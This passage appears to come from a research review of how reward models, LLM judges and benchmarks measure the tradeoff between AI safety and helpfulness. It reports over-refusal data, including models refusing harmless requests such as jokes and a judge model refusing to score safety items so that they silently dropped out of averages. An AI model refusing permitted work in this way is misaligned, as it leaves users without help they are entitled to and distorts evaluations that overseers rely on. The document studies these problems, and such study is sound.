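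Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both goals makes reward models worse than specialists, and on some tests it clearly did. On requests for dangerous information, the mixed models preferred the refusal only 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness-only models. But a specialist that always prefers refusals can score that high without telling prompts apart. On XSTest, only the mixed models told prompts apart to any real extent.

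To measure what joint training loses, the researchers took the items that at least one of the two specialists got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right, which they call retention. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. Retention was highest for simple behaviour, at 87% for refusing offensive requests and 96% on one set of general instructions, while it ranged from 24% to 48% on the adversarial LLMBar sets.

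However, low retention is weak evidence that the mixed models lost anything. One specialist nearly always scores the refusal higher and the other nearly always scores the answer higher, so at least one of them is right on almost every safety prompt. Retention is therefore close to the mixed model's accuracy. On the dangerous requests, retention was 43% and accuracy was 42%. On the XSTest prompts that call for a refusal, both were 86%.

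### Shared neurons pull in two directions

For each specialist, the researchers also selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. When they set these neurons to zero in the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest prompts that call for a refusal and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on those that call for an answer. The average of the two stayed at 52%. The neurons evidently supported a general preference for refusing, since removing them made the models less inclined to refuse but no better at telling the prompts apart.

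About half of the neurons selected for at least one specialist were selected for both, compared with 30% when neurons were chosen at random from the same layers. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons that belonged to only one specialist lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

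Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each test +1 if both sets of activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, against +0.38 for random neurons, so helpfulness and harmlessness seem to compete for the same neurons on those tests. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, which is close to no pattern.

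All these models are small by current standards. The researchers trained every parameter to keep the models interpretable, and they lacked the computing budget to do this with larger ones. The data also have well-known defects. Bai and colleagues' results on model size suggest that a larger model might represent harm separately from refusal, so these experiments can't show that the conflict is unavoidable.

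### More samples don't make refusals more helpful

When the reward can't separate the safe responses a model usually writes, sampling more of them may not help. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt, which could have produced a few that were much better. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each response safe or unsafe, and a judge scored its helpfulness from 1 to 5. More than 30% of the responses to safety prompts scored 1 for helpfulness, and sampling more did not shift the distribution of scores.

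Both findings are less surprising than they sound. The judge's instructions define a score of 1 as a response that provides no useful information for the task, and say not to lower a score because the response is illegal or dangerous, so a plain refusal gets a 1 almost by definition and detailed instructions for a crime could get a 5. Drawing more samples from the same model also shouldn't change the distribution. It can only turn up more of the rare good responses, which might be useful for training.

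The researchers also tested that possibility. For each prompt, they paired the safe response that a reward model scored highest with the unsafe response it scored lowest, then trained Llama 3 on these pairs with DPO. When a prompt had no unsafe responses, they used the worst safe one as the rejected response. They trained on the two goals one after the other or together.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
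|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary safety pairs only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Ordinary helpfulness pairs only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| One goal after the other, 16 samples | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| One goal after the other, 32 samples | 97.9% | 34.4% |
| One goal after the other, 64 samples | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| Both goals together, 16 samples | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| Both goals together, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

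Training on both goals at once (joint training) helped more than adding samples did. Quadrupling the number of samples made no difference in joint training, and in sequential training the win rate fell and then rose.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt limits the reward. This is true if a helpful response has to do what the user asked, since no safe response can fulfil a request for bomb-making instructions. But under a rule like OpenAI's, which also gives credit for offering alternatives, some refusals can earn much more than others. So the limit depends on the scoring rule at least as much as on the prompt.

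### Combining harmful and harmless requests

To fix this, they keep the scoring rule and change the prompts. They select safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 and combine each with an unrelated, harmless request. For example, a user might ask for help planning a birthday party and also ask how to get into a neighbour's email. The model can then give a response that is both safe and helpful by planning the party and declining the rest, and safe responses can differ greatly in how well they plan the party.

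A language model writes four versions of each combined prompt, and the model in training answers each version eight times. The researchers discard versions where all eight responses are safe or all eight are unsafe. From the rest, they choose the version with the largest gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one, and use those two responses as a DPO pair.

They replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 such examples. After Llama 3 was trained on both goals together, 96.5% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless and its helpfulness win rate was 79.1%. The best competing method, which selected pairs from ordinary prompts, reached 94.0% and 70.1%. In another experiment, adding up to 5,000 combined prompts to a fixed set of safety data raised the win rate to as much as 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%. This also increased the total amount of data, so the combined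 prompts may not explain all of the improvement.

The harmlessness results probably look somewhat better than they should, because the same version of Llama Guard chose the training pairs and graded the final test. None of the three benchmarks in the main comparison measures over-refusal. The win rates also come from ordinary requests, so they don't show whether the model's refusals of purely harmful requests became more useful, which was the problem the researchers started with.

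### Grading how serious a violation is

A safety score with more than two levels gives reinforcement learning more differences between responses to learn from. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary safety classifiers make poor rewards because their probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. The paper's reward model takes a conversation and a written set of rules and gives a score between 0 and 1.

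To teach it about severity without new human labels, the researchers had a language model divide each category of harm, such as violence, into subcategories and rank these by seriousness. A language model then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each rule. The most lenient version forbids only the worst subcategory, and stricter ones forbid more. A stricter rule should catch everything that a more lenient one catches, but the rewritten rules didn't always do this, so the researchers kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter rule caught more than 95% of what the lenient one did. When they checked 100 of these pairs by hand, 85 had the intended order.

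The reward model then learned to score the same conversation differently under the two rules. In versions trained without the team's other form of data augmentation, the severity training raised accuracy on one set of held-out rule pairs from 58% to 76%. The test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, so this mainly confirms that the model learned what the researchers had taught it.

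They also used the reward model to train Mistral 7B with reinforcement learning. The reward was the safety score times a helpfulness score. The table shows averages over five sets of rules, written for organisations such as a film production company and a public prosecutor's office.

| Source of the safety score | Safety of trained model | Helpfulness of trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
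| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Severity-graded reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 |

With the graded reward, the model was safer and more helpful than with Llama Guard under all five sets of rules. It was somewhat less safe but much more helpful than with Llama 3.1 as a judge. (Llama Guard's results are identical for two of the sets, so one may be a copying error.) These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on severity, because the new reward model had also been trained to follow unfamiliar rules. Jiang and colleagues tested the model without each kind of training only on classification and ranking.

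Severity grading also doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing between safe responses. It separates mild violations from serious ones, which helps while a model still breaks the rules. But a curt refusal and a thoughtful one both have zero severity, because neither breaks a rule. In this experiment, the helpfulness score could separate them.

### How safety compares with other categories

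If safety rewards reach a ceiling sooner, we might expect reward models to score unusually well on the safety part of standard benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to *RewardBench*. In most of its tasks, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. *Poolwise* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks for six open reward models.

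| Category | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench*: ordinary chat | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| *RewardBench*: reasoning | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| *RewardBench*: safety | 69% | 85% | 94% |
| *RewardBench*: difficult chat | 56% | 75% | 89% |
| *RewardBench 2*: staying on topic | 51% | 81% | 97% |
| *RewardBench 2*: safety | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| *RewardBench 2*: factual accuracy | 52% | 67% | 80% |
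| *RewardBench 2*: maths | 45% | 60% | 76% |
| *RewardBench 2*: precise instructions | 30% | 41% | 49% |

Safety is among the highest-scoring categories on both benchmarks, but ordinary chat leaves the least room for improvement on the first, and staying on topic has a slightly higher average score on the second. Helpfulness includes both the easiest category and the hardest, which is following precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". So whether safety seems to reach its ceiling before helpfulness depends on which kind of helpfulness one compares it with.

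The safety part of *RewardBench 2* also favours models that rate refusals highly. Each of its 450 items has one response that correctly declines and three that comply, so a model that always ranks the refusal first gets every item right. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models scored 70% on it, compared with 33% for the mixed models, even though the mixed models were far better at distinguishing XSTest's harmful prompts from its harmless ones. The original *RewardBench* includes XSTest prompts that the model should answer, so it is harder to get a high safety score there by always preferring refusals.

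A few labels are also wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags an item whose "correct" response refuses, on copyright grounds, to write a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. But the audit flagged only six safety items, the fewest of any category it reviewed in the benchmark, so bad labels can't explain much of the scores.

The safety score moves easily for judges that read a prompt and choose between responses. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the judges themselves unchanged but gave them a page of written guidance for each category of *RewardBench 2*, developed from 100 example cases, and tested them on the remaining cases.

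| Judge | Safety, without and with guidance | Average of four other categories, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71% → 91% | 52% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 93% | 54% → 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% → 96% | 68% → 84% |

Safety improved about twice as much as the other categories did on average. The judges could evidently already recognise the relevant differences, and much of what they had to learn was probably the benchmark's convention about when to decline. A high safety score on this benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with that convention.

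In *VERA* (2026), judges adapted to general preference data improved in every comparable category of *RewardBench 2* except safety, where accuracy fell from 81% to 50% for an 8-billion-parameter model and to 57% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The adaptation data had no dedicated safety objective. The models had already learned to judge safety, but training on general preferences seems to have moved them back towards favouring responses that comply.

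Even a perfect score on these safety tests would not show that a reward model can distinguish between safe responses, because the tests compare declining with complying. A model could get every item right and still give a curt refusal and a useful one the same score. *RewardBench 2* has a category for equally good answers, but it uses simple questions such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should give nearly equal scores. Equal scores are a problem only when one response is better, as with the two refusals.

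The spread of a reward model's scores within a prompt also matters for training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with overall scores from about 50% to 69% produced similarly good language models through reinforcement learning, as long as their starting model and training prompts matched those of the language model. They also cite earlier work in which both accuracy and the variance of the scores for a single prompt affected the results.

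*Poolwise* separates score variation among responses to the same prompt from variation between prompts. On a general helpfulness dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. GRPO subtracts each group's average, so it can learn only from the remaining variation. The same measurement on harmful prompts, limited to safe responses, would show directly how much signal a reward model still provides for training a model that already refuses.

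## Whether evaluators favour refusals

Researchers often calculate win rates by having a language model judge which of two responses is better. The judge's developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. If such judges give refusals more credit than people do, win rates will understate how much helpfulness users would notice losing after safety training.

### How users and judges rated the same refusals

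*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyses nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare two models' responses, and pick one or declare a tie. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, such as saying that the model can't look up today's gold price.

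Users disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical refusals more. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons overall and only 4% of those against a normal answer. Longer refusals did better, as did refusals that engaged with the topic of the prompt.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The last three columns of the table count each tie as half a win.

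| Response | Users: wins | GPT-4o: wins | Llama 3: wins | Users: ties as half | GPT-4o: ties as half | Llama 3: ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 46% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% | 29% | 41% | 35% |

Counting only wins, ethical refusals do almost four times as well with GPT-4o as with users. But users declare far more ties, which lowers all their win rates. When a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4o scores ethical refusals 12 points higher than users do, and Llama 3 scores them 6 points higher. Neither model favours technical refusals in this way, and Llama 3 scores them lower than users do.

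These averages include pairs in which both models refused. Pasch also ran regressions that adjust for response length and for whether the other model refused. With ties again counted as half, these imply that an ethical refusal loses a response about 30 points with users, 20 with Llama 3 and 9 with GPT-4o. The judges therefore prefer answers to ethical refusals, but less strongly than users do.

Pasch suggests that judges reward ethical refusals because their training taught them to value them. The judges treat technical refusals differently, which fits this explanation. But the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts, so the judges may be reacting to a harmful request rather than to the ethical wording of the refusal.

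### A smaller gap in newer judges

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (March 2026), Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith looked for differences between the preferences of LLM judges and people without deciding beforehand what to look for. Using 27,734 pairs of responses from three human preference datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two responses down into a few features. Another model then described each feature in words.

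GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about six percentage points less credit than people did for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing. When requests were only potentially sensitive, Claude gave about four points less credit than people did for fulfilling them, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were closer to people.

The six-point gap corresponds to about three points of win rate. The measure is the change in a response's chance of winning when it goes from being the refusing response in a pair to being the complying one. If a judge picks the complying response 60% of the time, the refusing one wins 40%, and the measure is 20 points. If another judge picks the complying response 57% of the time, the measure is 14 points, which is six points lower even though the win rate is only three points lower.

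That is much smaller than the gap Pasch found for GPT-4o, but the prompts, people and methods all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that judges have become less biased.

The effect of such a bias on a model's overall win rate depends on how often refusals are compared with answers. Suppose a fifth of the comparisons in a test pair a refusal with an answer, and the tested model is always the one refusing. A bias that adds six points to its win rate on those comparisons raises its overall win rate by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. A three-point bias raises it by 0.6 points, and a bias as large as GPT-4o's adjusted gap of 21 points would raise it by 4.2. In Chatbot Arena, at most about 5% of pairs contained an ethical refusal, so the effects there would be at most about a quarter as large. If both models refuse equally often, the bias cancels out.

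For comparison, training on ordinary safety pairs alone lowered the helpfulness win rate by 14 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section. A bias of one or two points could obscure which of two closely matched models is better, but it could not explain a drop that large.

Judges have other, larger biases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response 61% of the time. Shuffling the order removes this position bias from the average, but it doesn't remove a bias towards refusals when one model refuses more than the other.

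### People and reward models prefer different refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate 3,840 responses to neutral-sounding requests. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book, or might want material to offend people with. The responses came in five styles:

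- a direct refusal without a reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, with general information but no usable details
- full compliance

People liked full compliance best, even when they had to imagine a malicious motive. Partial compliance came next, with less than half the negative effect of a direct refusal on measures such as satisfaction and helpfulness.

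Five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge ranked the styles quite differently. Partial compliance often came last, and several models ranked direct refusal first when their input showed the motive was malicious. The models also disagreed with one another, and not all of them favoured refusals. On requests that sounded openly harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

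Zheng and colleagues treat the low scores for partial compliance as a fault in the reward models. That is debatable, because they define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete response with no statement that the model is refusing. A reward model could reasonably mark such a response down as unhelpful, or as less honest than an open refusal. The ratings are also weak evidence of how people would react to real harm, since the researchers had screened all the responses for harmful content.

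### Judges pick a side when people are divided

People also disagree about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets in which several annotators had compared each pair of responses. In one, MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs. Most of these disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear requests, not mistakes.

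An ideal judge would call more ties on pairs where annotators disagreed. The tested judge picked a winner in 74% of those pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed.

In divided pairs where one response complied with a prompt from Anthropic's red-teaming data and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, 21 involved this kind of disagreement, and the benchmark's judge chose the complying response in all 21.

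This is compatible with Pasch's result, because Pasch's judges also preferred answers, only less strongly than the users who had asked for them. The same judge could therefore look biased towards refusals when compared with those users and against refusals when compared with a divided panel. The comparison with the panel is itself uncertain, because the panel may not be evenly divided. If most annotators preferred the complying response, a judge that chose it 68% of the time would simply be following the majority.

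When both responses refused, the judge had clear preferences about style:

| Feature of the refusal | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
| Plainly states that the model can't comply | 22% | 71% |

A preference for critical refusals could reinforce how models already tend to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and found that the refusals were mostly explicit and gave ethical reasons, often presenting the request itself as wrong. It isn't clear that evaluators choose critical refusals because of the criticism, though, since these refusals probably also contain more detail than a plain "I can't help with that".

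Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each response as full, partial or no compliance. In a sample of 100 responses, its labels matched human labels 95 times. Recognising a refusal seems much easier than deciding how good it is. A judge's preferences therefore have little effect on a simple refusal rate, but they can affect the win rates and rewards usually used to measure helpfulness.

### When the judge itself refuses

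A judge can distort a safety score without preferring either response. Menezes and colleagues, whose data mixtures for a Brazilian model were discussed earlier, used Claude to score responses on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a general test of assistants. Claude refused to score any response to two of the six items in the safety category.

The interface returns such a refusal as a normal result, not an error, so the software left the two items out and averaged the other four. The same thing had happened in eight earlier evaluation files from the project, and none of the reports had mentioned it. The team corrected them and now prints the number of scored items next to each average.

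Leaving out a third of the items can change a model's average a lot. If a model averages 9 out of 10 on the four scored items but would have scored 3 on each of the other two, its average over all six is 7. In this case every model lost the same two items, so the models were still compared on the same set. A judge that refused only when the response was harmful would bias the comparison more, because it would remove the failures and make the least safe models look safer.

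Lipphardt et al. (2026) ran into the same problem in *Dual Standards*, which compares how strictly companies moderate their chatbots on the web and through APIs. According to a summary by the anti-censorship project Lantern, they tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of what users do after a refusal, used a second model as the judge whenever a content filter blocked the main one. This keeps the blocked items in the data, but they are likely to be among the most sensitive, and a different model judged them. The two judges agreed on 89% of the responses that both labelled.

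Judges can also be too lenient. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model listed the steps and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the response because it discussed ethics.

### How a bias in the labels reaches the model

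Developers also use judges to label training data, and there a small bias can grow. Suppose that users would prefer the refusal in 40% of pairs that set a refusal against an answer, and a judge prefers it in 46%. If a share $q$ of the labels favours the refusal, the loss is lowest when the refusal's margin over the answer is

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1 - q}$$

This gives −0.41 for the users' labels and −0.16 for the judge's. In DPO, a margin of $m$ corresponds to a change of $m/\beta$ in the log-odds of the refusal over the answer. If a model starts out equally likely to give either response and $\beta = 0.1$, it would refuse 1.7% of the time when fully trained on the users' labels and 17% when fully trained on the judge's. A six-point difference in the labels therefore becomes a fifteen-point difference in the model's refusal rate. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and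 a real model has more than two possible responses, so the figures only illustrate how the bias can grow.

If the same kind of judge then grades the trained model, it also understates the harm from the extra refusals. When one of these refusals is compared with an answer, the judge prefers the refusal 46% of the time, while users would prefer it 40% of the time. A developer who picks the best version by this grade may keep one that refuses more than users want, and may then use that version to label the next round of data.

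Pasch warns of such a feedback loop but did not train any models. Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance, the style that reward models often ranked last. This would be expected if the rewards had shaped the models, but they did not show that these reward models had been used to train them.

A judge can also affect training by being too decisive. When annotators are evenly split over a kind of pair, training on their labels pushes the margin towards zero, but if a judge always picks the same side, the labels put no limit on the margin. In Zhang and colleagues' data the judge mostly picked the complying side, so training on such labels would make a model refuse less.

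Evaluator bias is a poor explanation for why refusals appear early in training. A constant bias shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Counting refusals also only requires the evaluator to recognise a refusal, which it does well.

### Users are not neutral judges of harm

A gap between judges' and users' ratings doesn't show that the judges are wrong. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's email wants an answer, but the neighbour doesn't get to rate it. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred full compliance even when they had to imagine a malicious motive, so we can't use their ratings to decide which requests a model should refuse. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, and notes that refusals can protect vulnerable users such as minors.

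User satisfaction is an unreliable guide to what is good for the user. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with answers the model had made up than with refusals. Explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all responses remained slightly lower than in a group that saw no refusals.

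What users do after a refusal is also hard to interpret. Models sometimes refuse and sometimes answer nearly identical prompts by chance, so Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after each outcome. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. One of those six had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request, so they probably didn't continue because they were satisfied.

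This defence of the judges works only for requests that could hurt someone. In Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Many of these were low-stakes requests, such as for a light-hearted joke or a way to cheat in a video game. The tool may have missed some harmful prompts, but for a harmless joke the user's verdict is good evidence that the model was wrong to refuse.

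Users also chose ethical refusals somewhat more often when a prompt was flagged as harmful. These refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts, 7% on unflagged ones and 15% on prompts about illegal activity. Pasch's comparison of users with the judges combines flagged and unflagged prompts, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from requests that models ought to refuse.

### How to tell a bias from a different standard

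The most direct test would measure the gap separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Raters who did not write the prompts and don't need the answers would first decide whether complying could hurt anyone. If judges were more generous to refusals than users were only on the harmful prompts, they would be giving more weight to other people's safety. If the gap were just as large on prompts that nearly all the raters considered harmless, the judges would be biased towards refusals.

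Researchers could also ask the judge to predict which response the user preferred and, separately, to choose the better response when harm to others counts. If the judge predicts users' votes accurately but chooses differently under the second instruction, it is applying a different standard from the users'. If it overrates refusals even when predicting users' votes, a different standard can't explain those errors.

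A third experiment would keep the prompt and the withheld information the same and change only the stated reason for refusing. One refusal would cite harm and the other a technical limit, and both would be the same length and offer equally useful alternatives. If a judge scored the refusal citing harm higher on harmless prompts, it would be rewarding the mention of ethics, since neither refusal protects anyone. Results on harmful prompts would be harder to interpret, because a judge could reasonably mark down the other refusal for falsely claiming inability.

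## How to measure a real tradeoff between safety and helpfulness

A tradeoff between safety and helpfulness is real only if no available training improves one without worsening the other. Biased judges can make safety training seem to reduce helpfulness more or less than it does. Even an accurately measured drop in helpfulness wouldn't prove a real tradeoff, because the developers might have trained the model badly.

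### Models on and off the frontier

Suppose researchers plot many models by safety and helpfulness. One model beats another outright if it scores at least as well on both goals and better on at least one. The models that no other model beats outright form the Pareto frontier, and moving along it to improve on one goal always means doing worse on the other. A model below the frontier, perhaps because of a poor training mix, can improve on one goal without getting worse on the other.

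The frontier between safety and helpfulness depends on which methods, data and models count as available. For example, Bai and colleagues' larger reward models showed less conflict between the two goals. A single model that beats the frontier is enough to disprove an apparent tradeoff, but failing to find one doesn't prove the tradeoff is real, because nobody can try every way of training.

Huang and colleagues, whose prompts each combine a harmful and a harmless request, compared several ways of training for safety and helpfulness at once. MODPO and MO-ODPO add constraints to the training objective, while RSDPO-W selects better preference pairs.

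| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| Combined prompts | 96.5% | 79.1% |

The combined prompts in the last row beat all the other methods on both goals. Without that row, MODPO, RSDPO-W and MO-ODPO would form the frontier, and raising harmlessness from 69% to 95% would appear to lower the win rate by six points. That apparent tradeoff came from the methods and their data.

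The order of training can also leave a model below the frontier. In the same team's earlier comparison with 16 samples per prompt, training on one goal after the other gave a much lower win rate than training on both together, while the number of harmless responses to 520 test requests differed by only one or two.

The choice of algorithm can also affect both safety and helpfulness. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to follow a language-learning company's safety rules, with Llama 3.1 8B providing the safety score. Reinforcement learning produced a model with a safety score of 0.93 and a helpfulness score of 3.04. Reward distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the size of the reward difference between two responses, did better on both, with scores of 0.995 and 3.43. Someone who tested only the first model might have blamed its low helpfulness on safety, when changing the algorithm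 improved both.

### How the scale changes the size of the cost

Suppose that further training raises a model's harmless response rate from 98% to 99% and lowers its helpfulness win rate from 50% to 48%.

| Scale | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +1 | −2 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | +0.70 | −0.08 |
| Failures | Half as many harmful responses | 4% more lost comparisons |

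In percentage points, the loss is twice the gain. In log-odds, the gain is almost nine times the loss.

Log-odds aren't a neutral scale either. Raising the share of harmless responses from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than three times the gain in the example. Yet it prevents only 9 harmful responses per 10,000 harmful requests, compared with 100 for the change in the example.

Huang and colleagues report the mean of the harmless rate and the win rate, which treats a point of one as worth a point of the other. By this measure, the model in the example got worse, falling from 74 to 73.5.

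The scale doesn't affect whether one model beats another outright, because percentages and log-odds put scores in the same order. It matters when one goal improves and the other gets worse, and then no scale can determine whether the change is worthwhile. That depends on how bad a harmful response is compared with a slightly worse answer, and on how common harmful requests are. If a share $p$ of all requests is harmful, the change in the example prevents $0.01p$ harmful responses per request and loses $0.02(1-p)$ comparisons. It is worthwhile if one harmful response is worse than

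$$\frac{2(1-p)}{p}$$

lost comparisons. This is 18 if one request in ten is harmful and 1,998 if one in a thousand is.

The right balance can therefore differ between users of the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes training that lets the company make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If those users send more harmful requests than others, a stricter boundary makes sense for them even if it would make the model too unhelpful for other users.

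### What a full safety score hides

Suppose that training cuts a model's failures from 1 in 1,000 harmful requests to 1 in 10,000, and that its helpfulness win rate falls by two points. On a test with 500 harmful requests, the model has a 61% chance of a perfect score before the training and a 95% chance afterwards. A perfect score is the most likely result both times, so the training would seem to have reduced helpfulness without improving safety. The test's ceiling hides the improvement, unlike a reward ceiling, which would prevent it. If the helpfulness test also missed the two-point drop, the training would seem to have had no effect.

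Anthropic's older models came close to this ceiling. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary, describes the harmful-request test as saturated at 99.78% and treats refusals of benign requests as the real test. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. We can't tell from these two figures whether the extra refusals made the model any safer.

A harder test can give very different results for the same change. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm, first without a system prompt and then on its consumer site, where the model has one.

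| Test | Without system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single risky requests | 99.30% | 100% |
| Refusals of single benign requests | 0% | 0.45% |
| Long conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |

On single requests, the system prompt seems to raise safety by 0.7 points and over-refusal by almost half a point. In long conversations with a simulated user, it raises safety by 34 points. The conversation scores have wide margins of error, 14 points for the first and 7 for the second, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

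Even when scores are below the ceiling, small tests can't reliably detect small differences. For the difference between safety rates of 98% and 99% to be twice its standard error, each model needs about 1,200 harmful requests. The difference between win rates of 50% and 48% needs about 5,000 comparisons per model. Many studies don't check whether their differences could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

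### Testing both kinds of error

A good test includes harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. *EvalSafetyGap* lists over-refusal among six things that a safety test needs to specify before anyone can interpret its scores:

- what counts as harmful
- what access an attacker has
- how many attempts the attacker gets
- how the judge treats refusals and partial compliance
- how much the defence costs in usefulness and over-refusal
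- the exact model version, system prompt, settings and tools

Developers now often report both errors. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* pairs a score for avoiding unsafe output with a score for answering benign requests. Anthropic takes its harmful and benign prompts from the same policy areas and languages. The table shows the error rates for four Anthropic models.

| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmful responses, with system prompt | Over-refusal, with system prompt |
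|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gives fewer harmful responses and refuses fewer benign requests than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, so a tradeoff can't explain its lead over them. Fable 5.1 gives more harmful responses than Fable 5, and its over-refusal rate is only 0.01 points lower. With the system prompt, the two Fable models are equally safe within the margin of error, and Fable 5.1 refuses fewer benign requests.

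The effect of the system prompt is easier to interpret than the differences between models, because the model's weights stay the same. In all four models, the prompt reduced harmful responses and increased over-refusal. For Fable 5.1, harmful responses fell by 4.86 points and over-refusal rose by 0.34 points. If one sensitive request in a hundred is harmful, the prompt causes about seven extra refusals for each harmful response it prevents. If one in ten is harmful, it causes fewer than one. These figures are only a rough guide, because real requests may be easier or harder than the test prompts. They also don't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable, since a better prompt might reduce both errors.

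Successive models sometimes improve on both safety and helpfulness. Anthropic (2026) gave its small models 61 harmful coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, and ran each ten times. Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the harmful requests and helped with 88.7% of the permitted ones, while the newer Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. On similar tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more permitted ones. Neither result isolates the effect of safety training, because new models differ from old ones in many other ways. But the Haiku result shows that the older model was below the frontier Anthropic could reach by 2026.

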